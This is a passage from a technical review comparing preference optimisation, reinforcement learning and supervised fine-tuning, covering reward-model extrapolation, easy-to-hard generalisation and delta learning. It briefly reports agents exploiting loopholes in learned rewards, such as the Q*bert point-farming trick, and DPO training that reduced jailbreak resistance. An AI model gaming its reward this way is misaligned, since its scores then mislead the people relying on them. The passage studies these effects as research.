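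Per-step DPO uses wrong solutions to locate the harmful steps. The model writes several continuations after each step of a failed solution. If 60% of the continuations after step 3 reach the right answer, but only 5% do after step 4, step 4 is probably the mistake. Training contrasts the solution up to that mistake with a correct solution. This method matched SFT on eight times as much data, whereas training on the model's own correct solutions matched SFT on twice as much. Ordinary DPO, which contrasted whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, was no better than SFT.

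GRPO and ordinary DPO both penalise a wrong solution as a whole, including any good steps it contains. This helps explain the small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO. Xiong and colleagues suggest that judging only the final answer may be too coarse.

Later results are more favourable to this coarse signal. According to Jiang and colleagues, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that penalising wrong answers, without rewarding correct ones, often matches or exceeds standard reinforcement learning. The penalty moves probability to other answers the model was already fairly likely to give. That should work best when some of those answers are correct, which may be why prompts with only wrong answers did so much harm in the Reinforce experiments.

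### Does copying generalise worse?

A model trained to copy answers also has to handle prompts that differ from those in its training set. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the rules of a task after training. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task switched from compass directions to instructions such as "left" and "slightly right".

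Reinforcement learning raised success under the new card rules from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT. Reinforcement learning still needed SFT first, because the model had to learn the output format.

Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure of SFT but found a different cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Every training prompt had described the same rules, so the model could learn to ignore the description. The researchers checked this with a fake test, in which the prompt gave new commands but the program still accepted only the old ones. The SFT model succeeded 93% of the time by ignoring the new commands.

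They then varied the commands during training and added chain-of-thought demonstrations, which spell out the reasoning before the answer. These are the Sokoban results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Original puzzle | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
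| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts were enough for new commands, but harder puzzles needed the written reasoning. With both, SFT beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test in the two games. The main exception was the five-card version of the card game, where the Llama model scored 37% with reinforcement learning and 23% with SFT.

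These results show that the collapse Chu and colleagues measured isn't inevitable, but they don't show that copying can replace reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues produced the reasoning demonstrations by training another model on each game with reinforcement learning and keeping only its correct answers, so SFT was copying solutions that reinforcement learning had helped to find. The comparison covers only two games and doesn't show whether varied prompts would also have helped reinforcement learning. More recent work still starts from the view that reinforcement learning generalises better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap for models that handle images and text by filtering the SFT data.

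### Copying answers or learning to judge them

Even with perfect answers to copy, it might be better to learn how to recognise a good answer than how to write one. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a simplified setting where every answer is a string of T bits. SFT trains a model on n perfect answers to predict each next bit. The alternative trains a reward model on n answers from an unchanged base model, each marked right or wrong, and then uses the reward model to pick the best of several new samples.

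The result depends on whether the model can represent the rule that generates the correct answers. If it can, and the demonstrations follow that rule exactly, SFT has the advantage on long answers. Suppose an answer has T bits and only the last one counts towards the reward. The bound on SFT's error then grows with log T, while the bound for best-of-n can grow with T. For an answer of 1,000 bits, log T is only 6.9. Learning the reward model is harder here because each string has a single score, while SFT has a correct target for every bit.

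Best-of-n can do better than SFT if the model can't represent the rule exactly. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case where SFT always gets the last bit wrong, even though one of the available models would always get it right. SFT weights every bit equally, so it chooses a model that matches the earlier bits better. SFT also trains the model on correct earlier bits, but the model has to continue from its own predictions when it writes an answer.

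Best-of-n can also do better than SFT when the model can represent the rule but the demonstrations don't follow it exactly. In another constructed case, SFT does no better than a coin toss until the number of examples reaches T/2 times the number of rules under consideration. The number of examples that best-of-n needs grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rules, and doesn't depend on T. Somerstep and colleagues think this partly explains a 2021 experiment on school mathematics, in which best-of-n with a learned reward model overtook SFT as the number of training problems grew.

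Best-of-n also needs good coverage, meaning here that the base model has at least some minimum chance of answering each prompt correctly. If that minimum falls from 50% to 1%, the bound on best-of-n's error becomes about 70 times as large. SFT doesn't depend on the base model in this way, because its correct answers come from elsewhere.

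## How can a reward model rank answers better than any it has seen?

A reward model can score a new answer above everything in its training data if it has learned which qualities make answers better and the new answer combines more of them. Suppose an answer can be correct, complete or clear, and these virtues are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The training set contains four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Score |
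|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 5 |
| Correct and clear | 4 |
| Correct only | 3 |
| Clear only | 1 |

A model that copies the best answer perfectly scores 5. A reward model sees only which answer in each pair is better, and it has to find a weight for each virtue. Three of the six comparisons are enough to settle whether each virtue helps or hurts:

- The correct and complete answer beats the correct and clear one, so completeness is worth more than clarity.
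- The correct and clear answer beats the one that is only correct, so clarity is worth more than nothing.
- The answer that is only correct beats the one that is only clear, so correctness is worth more than clarity.

All three weights must therefore be positive. No answer in the set has all three virtues, but one that did would rank first under any positive weights. With the true weights, it would score 6.

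The ranking alone doesn't determine the weights, since 2, 2 and 1 would give the same order. Noisy judgements contain more information if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A merely correct answer would then lose to a correct and clear one 73% of the time, and to a correct and complete one 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, the reward model could recover the weights of 3, 2 and 1.

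Without the answer that is only correct, weights of 3, 2 and −1 fit the remaining comparisons just as well, and they give the answer with all three virtues 4 points, one fewer than the correct and complete answer. Training that keeps the weights small would make the weight for clarity negative, because a bonus for completeness and an equal penalty for clarity would account for the complete answer's win over the clear one. The extrapolation therefore depended on a comparison between two losing answers, worth 4 and 3 points, that copying the best answer would not have used.

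The example also assumes that the values of separate virtues add up. Perhaps an answer that is both complete and clear has to be so long that nobody wants to read it, and is really worth only 4. The reward model would still score it at 6, because no answer in the set has both virtues, so no comparison could show that the score is too high.

### Beating the best demonstration

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on eight Atari games with T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). For each game, they recorded 12 attempts by a partly trained agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by score. They then trained a reward network on pairs of clips, labelling the clip from the higher-ranked recording as better. The network gives each moment of play a reward and adds up the rewards over the clip, so the method also relies on quality being additive.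 Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen. Finally, they used PPO to train a new agent on the learned reward, without giving it access to the true score.

The table compares the new agent's average score with the demonstrations and with an imitation method that learned from the same recordings.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
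|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while imitation scored below the average demonstration in all eight. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest reward to a moment when every alien was destroyed and the player's barriers were intact. None of the demonstrations had destroyed all the aliens.

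Beating the best demonstration is a demanding standard, but the demonstrations were poor and left plenty of room for improvement. Each T-REX score is also the best of three training runs. The rankings may not explain all of the extrapolation. In most games, the clip from the better recording started no earlier than the other clip. Brown and colleagues note that this encourages the network to give higher rewards as a game progresses. That assumption is useful in many games but doesn't come from the rankings.

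T-REX needed few labels, since 12 recordings give only 66 pairs. An earlier method combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons collected during training, but it beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. However, its demonstrations were far better than T-REX's and so harder to beat.

The method also worked on two simulated robots whose task was to move forward as fast as possible. With the weakest demonstrations, the one-legged Hopper travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 in the best of those demonstrations. An agent trained on the true reward travelled 15.9.

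### Failures and lucky successes

T-REX scored zero on Hero, a maze game where the player must also blow up walls, rescue people and fight enemies. When Brown and colleagues trained it on recordings of human beginners, it failed on two more maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. In these games, the value of a move often depends on what the player has already done, and a sum of separate rewards may not capture that well.

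The learned reward also matched the true score poorly on Pong. It was higher for long games without a clear winner, so the agent beat the best demonstration but still lost on average. The match was also weak on Ant, a four-legged robot. With the better of two sets of demonstrations, the trained robot travelled 7.3 units, while the best demonstration had reached 54.6.

In Q*bert, the agent scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration even though the learned reward extrapolated poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward measured good play accurately.

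Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the Hopper ranking to see how many wrong labels T-REX could tolerate. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, but that threshold doesn't apply to every task. When crowd workers ranked the Atari recordings, 37% of their labels for Beam Rider were wrong, yet T-REX scored slightly more than it had with perfect rankings. On Enduro, 41% were wrong and the agent scored almost nothing. The effect of errors probably depends on which comparisons they reverse as well as how many.

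### When is an improvement guaranteed?

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees a policy trained on a learned reward will beat the average demonstration:

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε_max / (1 − γ)

J* is the best possible policy's total true reward, and J_D is the demonstrations' average total true reward, so the left side is the room for improvement. On the right, ε_max is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and ε_Φ measures how much the situations the trained policy encounters differ from those the best policy encounters. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

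Suppose the best possible total is 80, the demonstrations average 50 and ε_Φ is 5. The guarantee then requires 200 × ε_max to be less than 25, so the largest error in any reward must be below 0.125. If the demonstrations average 74, the largest error must be below 0.005, so the guarantee is much harder to meet when the demonstrations are good.

The theorem compares the policy with the average demonstration, which is the easiest of the three standards. Its proof also works for the best demonstration if that demonstration's total replaces the average. If the best demonstration scored 70 in the first example, the largest allowed error would fall from 0.125 to 0.025.

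The condition depends on the largest reward error anywhere, including in situations no sensible policy would reach, so a reward model could fail it and still train an excellent policy. A small average error on the demonstrations isn't enough to meet the condition, since the error may be much larger elsewhere and training can steer the policy towards situations with overestimated rewards. The ε_Φ term further limits the theorem's usefulness, because nobody can measure it without knowing the best policy, and requiring it to be small comes close to assuming that training has already succeeded.

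### How comparisons narrow down the reward

The same paper explains why rankings help a reward model find the right weights. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A comparison divides this space in two with a flat boundary and rules out the half in which the losing example would score higher. Brown and colleagues call this a half-space constraint. If each randomly chosen comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong weights, then removing x% of them takes

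k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. Seven comparisons remove 99% of the wrong weights, and ten remove 99.9%.

Real comparisons are less informative than this suggests because they overlap. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, but the 11 pairs of neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. If each of those 11 comparisons halved the possibilities, one in 2,048 would remain.

The weightings that fit the comparisons must also rank new answers the same way. In the three-virtue example, if every direction in the space of weightings is equally likely, the full ranking leaves 1/24 of them, and all of those rank the answer with three virtues first. Without the answer whose only virtue is correctness, 1/4 of the weightings remain, and only a quarter of those rank the three-virtue answer first. If a feature is the same in every example, it cancels out of every pair, so more comparisons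 can't determine its weight.

Knowing only which behaviour is best can leave the rewards for the others uncertain. Brown and colleagues describe a choice between three actions, where one is best and one is far worse than the rest. A demonstration of the best action is consistent with a reward that scores the other two equally low. If the best action later stops working, that reward gives no reason to avoid the worst one, whereas a full ranking does.

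D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) creates rankings without human judges. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then replaces a share of that policy's actions with random ones (2% to 100% in the Atari tests). Play usually gets worse as this share rises, so D-REX labels the attempt with fewer random actions in each pair as better and trains a reward model on these pairs.

The reward model therefore learns from attempts that are mostly no better than the demonstrations, yet the policies trained on it beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. In Breakout, the average score was 95, while the best demonstration scored 59. The huge score on Q*bert came from what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole. To check that the reward model hadn't just learned to keep the game going, they trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step it survived.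 The D-REX agents did better in every game except Pong. Geng and colleagues report a related effect in language models trained with DPO on pairs of weak answers.

### From easy problems to hard ones

A reward model must also extrapolate when prompts are harder than those in its training data. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained answering models and reward models on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five. They hypothesised that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so reward models should handle harder problems better than answering models do.

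Their main reward models scored the individual steps of a solution. They sampled many solutions to each problem and took a weighted vote, in which higher-scoring solutions counted for more. This beat an ordinary majority vote, and the advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of the test problems by re-ranking 1,024 samples. Among models trained only on easy problems, the best majority-vote result was 46.0%, although that vote used 256 samples.

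Sun and colleagues then used the reward models for reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy of models with 7 billion parameters, starting from two different sets of worked solutions to the easy problems.

| Training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems, final answers only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
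| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

In the last row, the reward model could help on hard problems whose answers were never used in training. The gain over the row above was less than one percentage point in both cases, or about two problems out of roughly 260. Most of the overall improvement came on easy problems. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate set that included hard problems, so the answers to hard problems had some indirect influence. Re-ranking therefore gives better evidence than reinforcement learning that these judges generalised to harder problems.

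The choice of algorithm mattered too. When repeated rounds of DPO used the reward model on all the MetaMath problems, accuracy on the hard ones fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. In programming, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 3.3% of interview-level tasks with one sample, and 10.7% when a reward model trained on introductory tasks selected the best of 16.

Scoring steps may generalise because a hard solution can consist largely of familiar steps in a new combination. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a system in which a learned judge checks each step before the model continues. A model that finds the correct next step 30% of the time would complete a ten-step solution in about six of every million attempts. If a perfect judge let it try each step up to 20 times, it would succeed 99% of the time. The judge only has to recognise one correct step at a time, even when the model would almost never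 write the complete solution unaided. The paper's guarantee covers new problems from the same source, but not harder ones.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that models trained to write answers don't generalise well across difficulty levels. Training helps most on problems of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrinks as the gap grows in either direction. This fits the hypothesis that judges have an advantage, but the finding is about answering models, not judges. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, when each model gave a single answer, SFT on easy problems alone scored at most 3.2 points lower across the whole test than SFT on every level.

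### Harder problems and stronger answers

Later tests with harder problems were less encouraging. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find the first mistake in 3,400 step-by-step solutions. Existing reward models typically failed to generalise beyond two common sets of easier problems. General language models asked to criticise each solution did better, as did a reward model trained on human labels for each step.

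One likely cause is that many reward models learned from automatic labels, which count a step as good if continuing from it often leads to the right final answer. On harder problems, a correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 3.5% of those for school mathematics problems and 51.8% of those for problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.

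*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder again. It used 200 solutions by leading models of the time to recent Olympiad-level problems, and human experts graded every step. The strongest reward model from ProcessBench scored 78.3 there but 37.3 on the same task with the new solutions. The score is high only if a judge both accepts correct solutions and finds the errors in faulty ones. A judge that accepts 95% of correct solutions but finds the errors in only 10% of faulty ones scores 18. Weak judges failed in this way, marking nearly every step as correct.

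The drop reflects more than difficulty, because the solutions came from stronger models and the graders also counted a true but poorly justified step as a mistake. Even so, the general model GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the same task, well above any specialised reward model. Broad mathematical ability seems to have helped more than training on scored steps from easier problems.

How well a judge catches wrong answers depends on the strength of the model that wrote them, as well as on the difficulty of the problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that judges reject a smaller share of wrong answers when more capable models wrote them. It also finds that a stronger judge was hardly more useful than a weak one on very hard problems. This is an obstacle to continued improvement, because preference optimisation strengthens the policy while a fixed reward model stays the same.

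Reward models can also fail to transfer when the new prompts are no harder. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from much smaller teacher models. They tested both on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. One larger model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. Some larger models did worse than their teachers on new data.

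Le and colleagues suggest that training moves the larger model's internal features towards the peculiarities of one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving those features too far from where they started. This often improved transfer, but one model with the penalty still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on a new helpfulness dataset. The datasets differed in prompts, writing styles and labelling rules, so the result doesn't measure how well a reward model ranks unusually good answers to familiar prompts.

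Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where experts can check the steps of a solution. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that training on easily checked tasks will carry over to research tasks that even experts find hard to judge. It argues that models do well on some loosely defined tasks, such as writing, because developers trained them on similar tasks with human feedback or self-critique. If so, their success on those tasks gives little reason to expect success where human judgement is unreliable.

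### Choosing the comparisons

The three-virtue example suggests that a reward model needs comparisons between answers that aren't the best, but a common way of collecting data leaves most of them out. Developers often sample n answers and pair the best with one of the others. If the example's four answers are equally likely and n is 2, one in six pairs compares the correct and clear answer with the one that is only correct, which is the comparison that shows clarity is good. When n is 16, the sample almost always includes the correct and complete answer, which is picked as the best, so fewer than one pair in 100 contains that comparison.

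Pukdee and colleagues show that as n increases, the score gaps grow roughly in proportion to n, but how well the comparisons cover the differences that matter can shrink exponentially. In their test on synthetic data, a larger n was better when comparisons were scarce, but with 131,072 comparisons, pairs from two samples gave up to 10 points higher accuracy than pairs from eight.

They found only part of this pattern with real prompts and answers from a language model. With n at 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n at 2, but required twice as many generated answers. Small n caught up as the data grew but didn't overtake large n. Finding the best of 16 answers by comparing two at a time takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs would need about 31,000 judgements. Large n therefore saves labelling only if a judge can pick the best of many answers at a glance, as may be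 possible with images.

The quality of the sampled answers also matters, because it determines which score gaps are wide. In a safety test by Pukdee and colleagues, where the useful distinction was between harmful and acceptable answers, sampling more low-scoring answers improved the reward model's accuracy. Sampling more high-scoring answers reduced accuracy, both in that test and in mathematics, where the reward model had to separate correct solutions from plausible wrong ones. These tests measured accuracy on chosen types of comparison and didn't check whether the reward model could rank answers that were better than any in its data.

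A reward model may still need better examples to rank excellent answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies reward models that score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and improves the rubric by comparing pairs of answers. On medical questions, comparing good answers more often led to basic corrections, such as penalties for obvious mistakes, while comparing great answers more often led to finer changes, such as splitting a complex criterion into parts or requiring stronger checks. A reward model can learn the value of clarity from weak answers if some are clearer than others, but it can't learn from them about a quality they all lack.

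## Does preference training beat copying on the same data?

Preference optimisation usually beats copying the chosen answers when a reliable judge has labelled the pairs. The most direct evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, who trained language models on answers no better than the models could already write. They predicted that copying such answers would either leave a model unchanged or make it worse, but that training it to prefer the better of two weak answers would still improve it. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where the delta is the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair.

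If a model's usual answers are already better than those in the data, it exceeds the yardsticks before training begins. These experiments therefore also need the starting model's score as a baseline.

### Counting bold headings

The cleanest test measured the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, write answers with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on 16,384 examples. The training prompts asked for bold sections but didn't say how many.

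| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

No training answer in the successful DPO run had more than three headings, but the trained model averaged 81. The model therefore beat the best answer anywhere in the set, which is the strictest test and applies here because heading counts are comparable across prompts. The last two rows are controls. Reversing the preference labels cut the count to about one, and training on pairs with equal counts hardly changed it. The increase therefore came from the direction of the preference, not from DPO training in general.

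The trained model also uses far more formatting than any reader would want. In one example, it put nearly every word in bold. The pairs taught the model that three headings are better than two, but they included no answer with too many, so the model could not learn a limit from them. If the goal was a well-organised answer, DPO almost certainly made the model worse.

All three SFT models also missed their targets, writing more headings than their training answers contained, so exceeding the data isn't enough to show extrapolation here. Comparing with the starting model is more informative. Copying answers with three headings lowered the starting model's heading count from 5.9 to 4.4, while training it to prefer those answers to ones with two headings raised the count.

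### Learning from weaker models' answers

General quality is harder to improve than the number of headings in an answer. In a pilot study before the headings test, Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers from many models, and removed the answers from the stronger models. The strongest remaining model was Vicuna-33B, rated 1,091 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the larger of the two models they trained, was rated 1,176.

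In a separate test, the 8B model was trained on pairs in which the chosen answer was its own and the rejected answer came from the 3B model in the same family, so no chosen answer could be better than what the 8B model already wrote. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on weaker models' chosen answers | 56.1 |
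| DPO on the same pairs | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers preferred to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers preferred to its own | 63.2 |

On the weak pairs, DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT but only 0.6 points ahead of the untrained model, so nearly all of its lead came from SFT making the model worse. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, SFT cut the score from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO raised it to 26.3. However, DPO lowered the model's programming score by about a point. The smaller 3B model gained 1.2 points from DPO on the weak pairs and lost 3.8 from SFT.

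The gain from the model's own answers was smaller still, at 0.4 points. Much of that could be due to chance, although reversing the labels moved the score in the opposite direction, as the hypothesis predicts.

### A full recipe built from small models

The gain was larger in a bigger test by Geng and colleagues, which adapted Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models. Tülu 3's preference data contains answers from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o picked the best ones at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B starting model but replaced all the answers. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen answer and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one, so they didn't need a judge.

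DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0. The two results are best treated as a tie, because both groups trained with several random seeds and kept the best run. About two thirds of the 6.2-point gain came from three benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, competition mathematics and a test of truthfulness, while general reasoning scores hardly changed.

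The small Qwen model's overall score of 57.5 was close to the starting model's, but in competition mathematics it scored 63.1, compared with the starting model's 31.2. The chosen answers in that subject therefore came from a much stronger model, and the trained model's score of 42.6 was still well below the Qwen model's.

Another version of the recipe, with chosen answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and rejected ones from the 1B version, gives a cleaner result. On school mathematics, the 3B model scored 75.7 and the starting model 76.0, but DPO raised the starting model to 81.5. This result comes closest to beating the second yardstick, the best sampled answer to each prompt, because each prompt had only two answers. However, the 3B model's score only roughly represents that yardstick, because the test questions weren't the training prompts and the larger model didn't always write the better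 answer. In the Qwen data, GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better 80.5% of the time.

Training a model to prefer one model's answers to another's also teaches it unwanted differences between the two. After training on the Qwen pairs, the model's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The Tülu 3 data lowered it too, but only to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the choice of models was the cause. The 3B Qwen model scored 57.6 on these tests and the 1.5B model 71.1, so the pairs favoured the model that was worse at resisting jailbreaks.

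### How good do the chosen answers need to be?

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to separate the effect of the chosen answers' quality from the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results after DPO improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

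To get most of the gain from preference training, the chosen answers needed to be roughly as good as the starting model's own. Answers from the much weaker 1.5B model still helped, but less, and answers better than the starting model's added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and it kept improving as they got better.

DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model even produced a larger gain than SFT on answers from the 72B model. The comparison is somewhat biased against SFT, because the starting model had already trained on human and GPT-4o answers and may have had little left to gain from more SFT.

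Two datasets made the trained model worse. Both paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is especially harmful when even the rejected answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

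Geng and colleagues also prove that the effect can occur in a simple classifier. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and a classifier is an arrow, θ, in the same d-dimensional space. It answers yes to inputs on the side it points towards and no to the rest. One arrow, θ*, always gives the correct answer. The accuracy of any other classifier depends only on its angle to θ*:

accuracy = 1 − angle(θ, θ*) / π

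A student then trains on labels from two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, and always prefers the label from θ_c. Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction

θ_c/|θ_c| − θ_r/|θ_r|

Let α be the cosine of a classifier's angle to θ*, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss. The part of the update that points towards θ* is α_c − α_r. It is positive whenever θ_c is the more accurate teacher, however poor both are. The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors. Training improves the student, at least initially, if

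(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · s

Here α_0 is the student's cosine, and s measures how closely the update's errors align with the student's own. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so s is usually close to zero.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student. A perfect copy of the better teacher would be only 70% accurate.

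The improvement can be tiny, though. If the errors of all three classifiers are exactly at right angles, stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. With much longer training, the teachers' errors dominate and accuracy falls towards 57%, lower than either teacher's. The proof therefore explains how weak pairs can improve a student, but not why the Tülu experiment gained six points. It also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for language models trained on much of the same text.

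### Earlier comparisons with human answers

Preference-trained models had beaten human-written answers several years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts and the summaries the posters had written. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 human comparisons and used PPO to train a policy against it. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to copy the human summaries, the figure was 43%.

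Part of the advantage came from longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

If the training answers are the human summaries, the policy beat the average training answer, which is the first yardstick. Each post had only one human summary, so that summary was also the best demonstration for the post. The comparisons also included model-written summaries, and the result doesn't show that the policy beat the best of those.

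The two methods also had different data. The copying model never used the comparisons, which took thousands of hours to collect. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't put the same amount of labelling time into high-quality demonstrations, so some of preference training's advantage may have come from the extra human effort.

They also compared PPO with best-of-n sampling from the supervised model. When the two reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries similar in quality, even though PPO had moved further from the supervised model. This suggests that the gain came mainly from the reward model, and that reinforcement learning was one of several ways to use it.

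*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser, supports that reading. The model first learned to copy human demonstrators, and a reward model then chose the best of its 64 answers to each question. People preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. This also passes the first yardstick, but by selecting among answers rather than by training the model further.

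In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) compared how well the two kinds of training teach a model to judge answers. Models trained on ranked answers were much better at telling good answers from worse ones than models trained to imitate the good ones. The advantage largely disappeared when answers were simply right or wrong. This comparison tested only judging, so it doesn't show whether a policy can write better answers than those in its data.

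### Translation, where plain DPO lost

In translation, the data for the two methods match more closely. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* that SFT limits a translation model to the quality of its reference translations, and that these are often flawed. When they translated a standard dataset into English, one automatic quality model scored their system's output above the human reference 73% of the time.

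They collected three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA, the 13-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve. Two automatic quality models scored all three. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The table shows average test scores from one of those quality models.

| Translation | From English | Into English |
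|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.47 | 80.10 |
| ALMA before further training | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 85.74 | 82.43 |

DPO did slightly worse than copying in both translation directions, and slightly worse than no further training. The method that worked, contrastive preference optimisation, adds the SFT loss on the chosen translation to a loss that resembles DPO's without the reference policy. Removing either loss made the results worse. As in Gui and colleagues' combined method, the SFT loss probably helps by keeping the probability of good answers from falling.

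The combined method beat the average human reference when translating both from and into English. Xu and colleagues didn't report what the best of the three translations would have scored on the test sentences, so it is unclear whether the method beat that score too. It beat GPT-4, one of the sources of its chosen translations, when translating from English, but scored slightly below it when translating into English.

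The same quality models had selected the training data and graded the results, which could have inflated the scores. As a check, four bilingual speakers rated the English translations the model produced for 400 Chinese sentences before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16. This is evidence that training improved the model, but the raters didn't compare the new method with SFT.

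The choice of rejected translations also mattered. When Xu and colleagues made them artificially, by deleting and swapping words in the chosen ones, the score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. A wide gap in quality between the chosen and rejected translations is not enough. A good model rarely scrambles its words, so it learns little from being trained not to. It learns more from a rejected translation that is fluent but omits a detail, because it might make that mistake itself.

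### When the judge is unreliable

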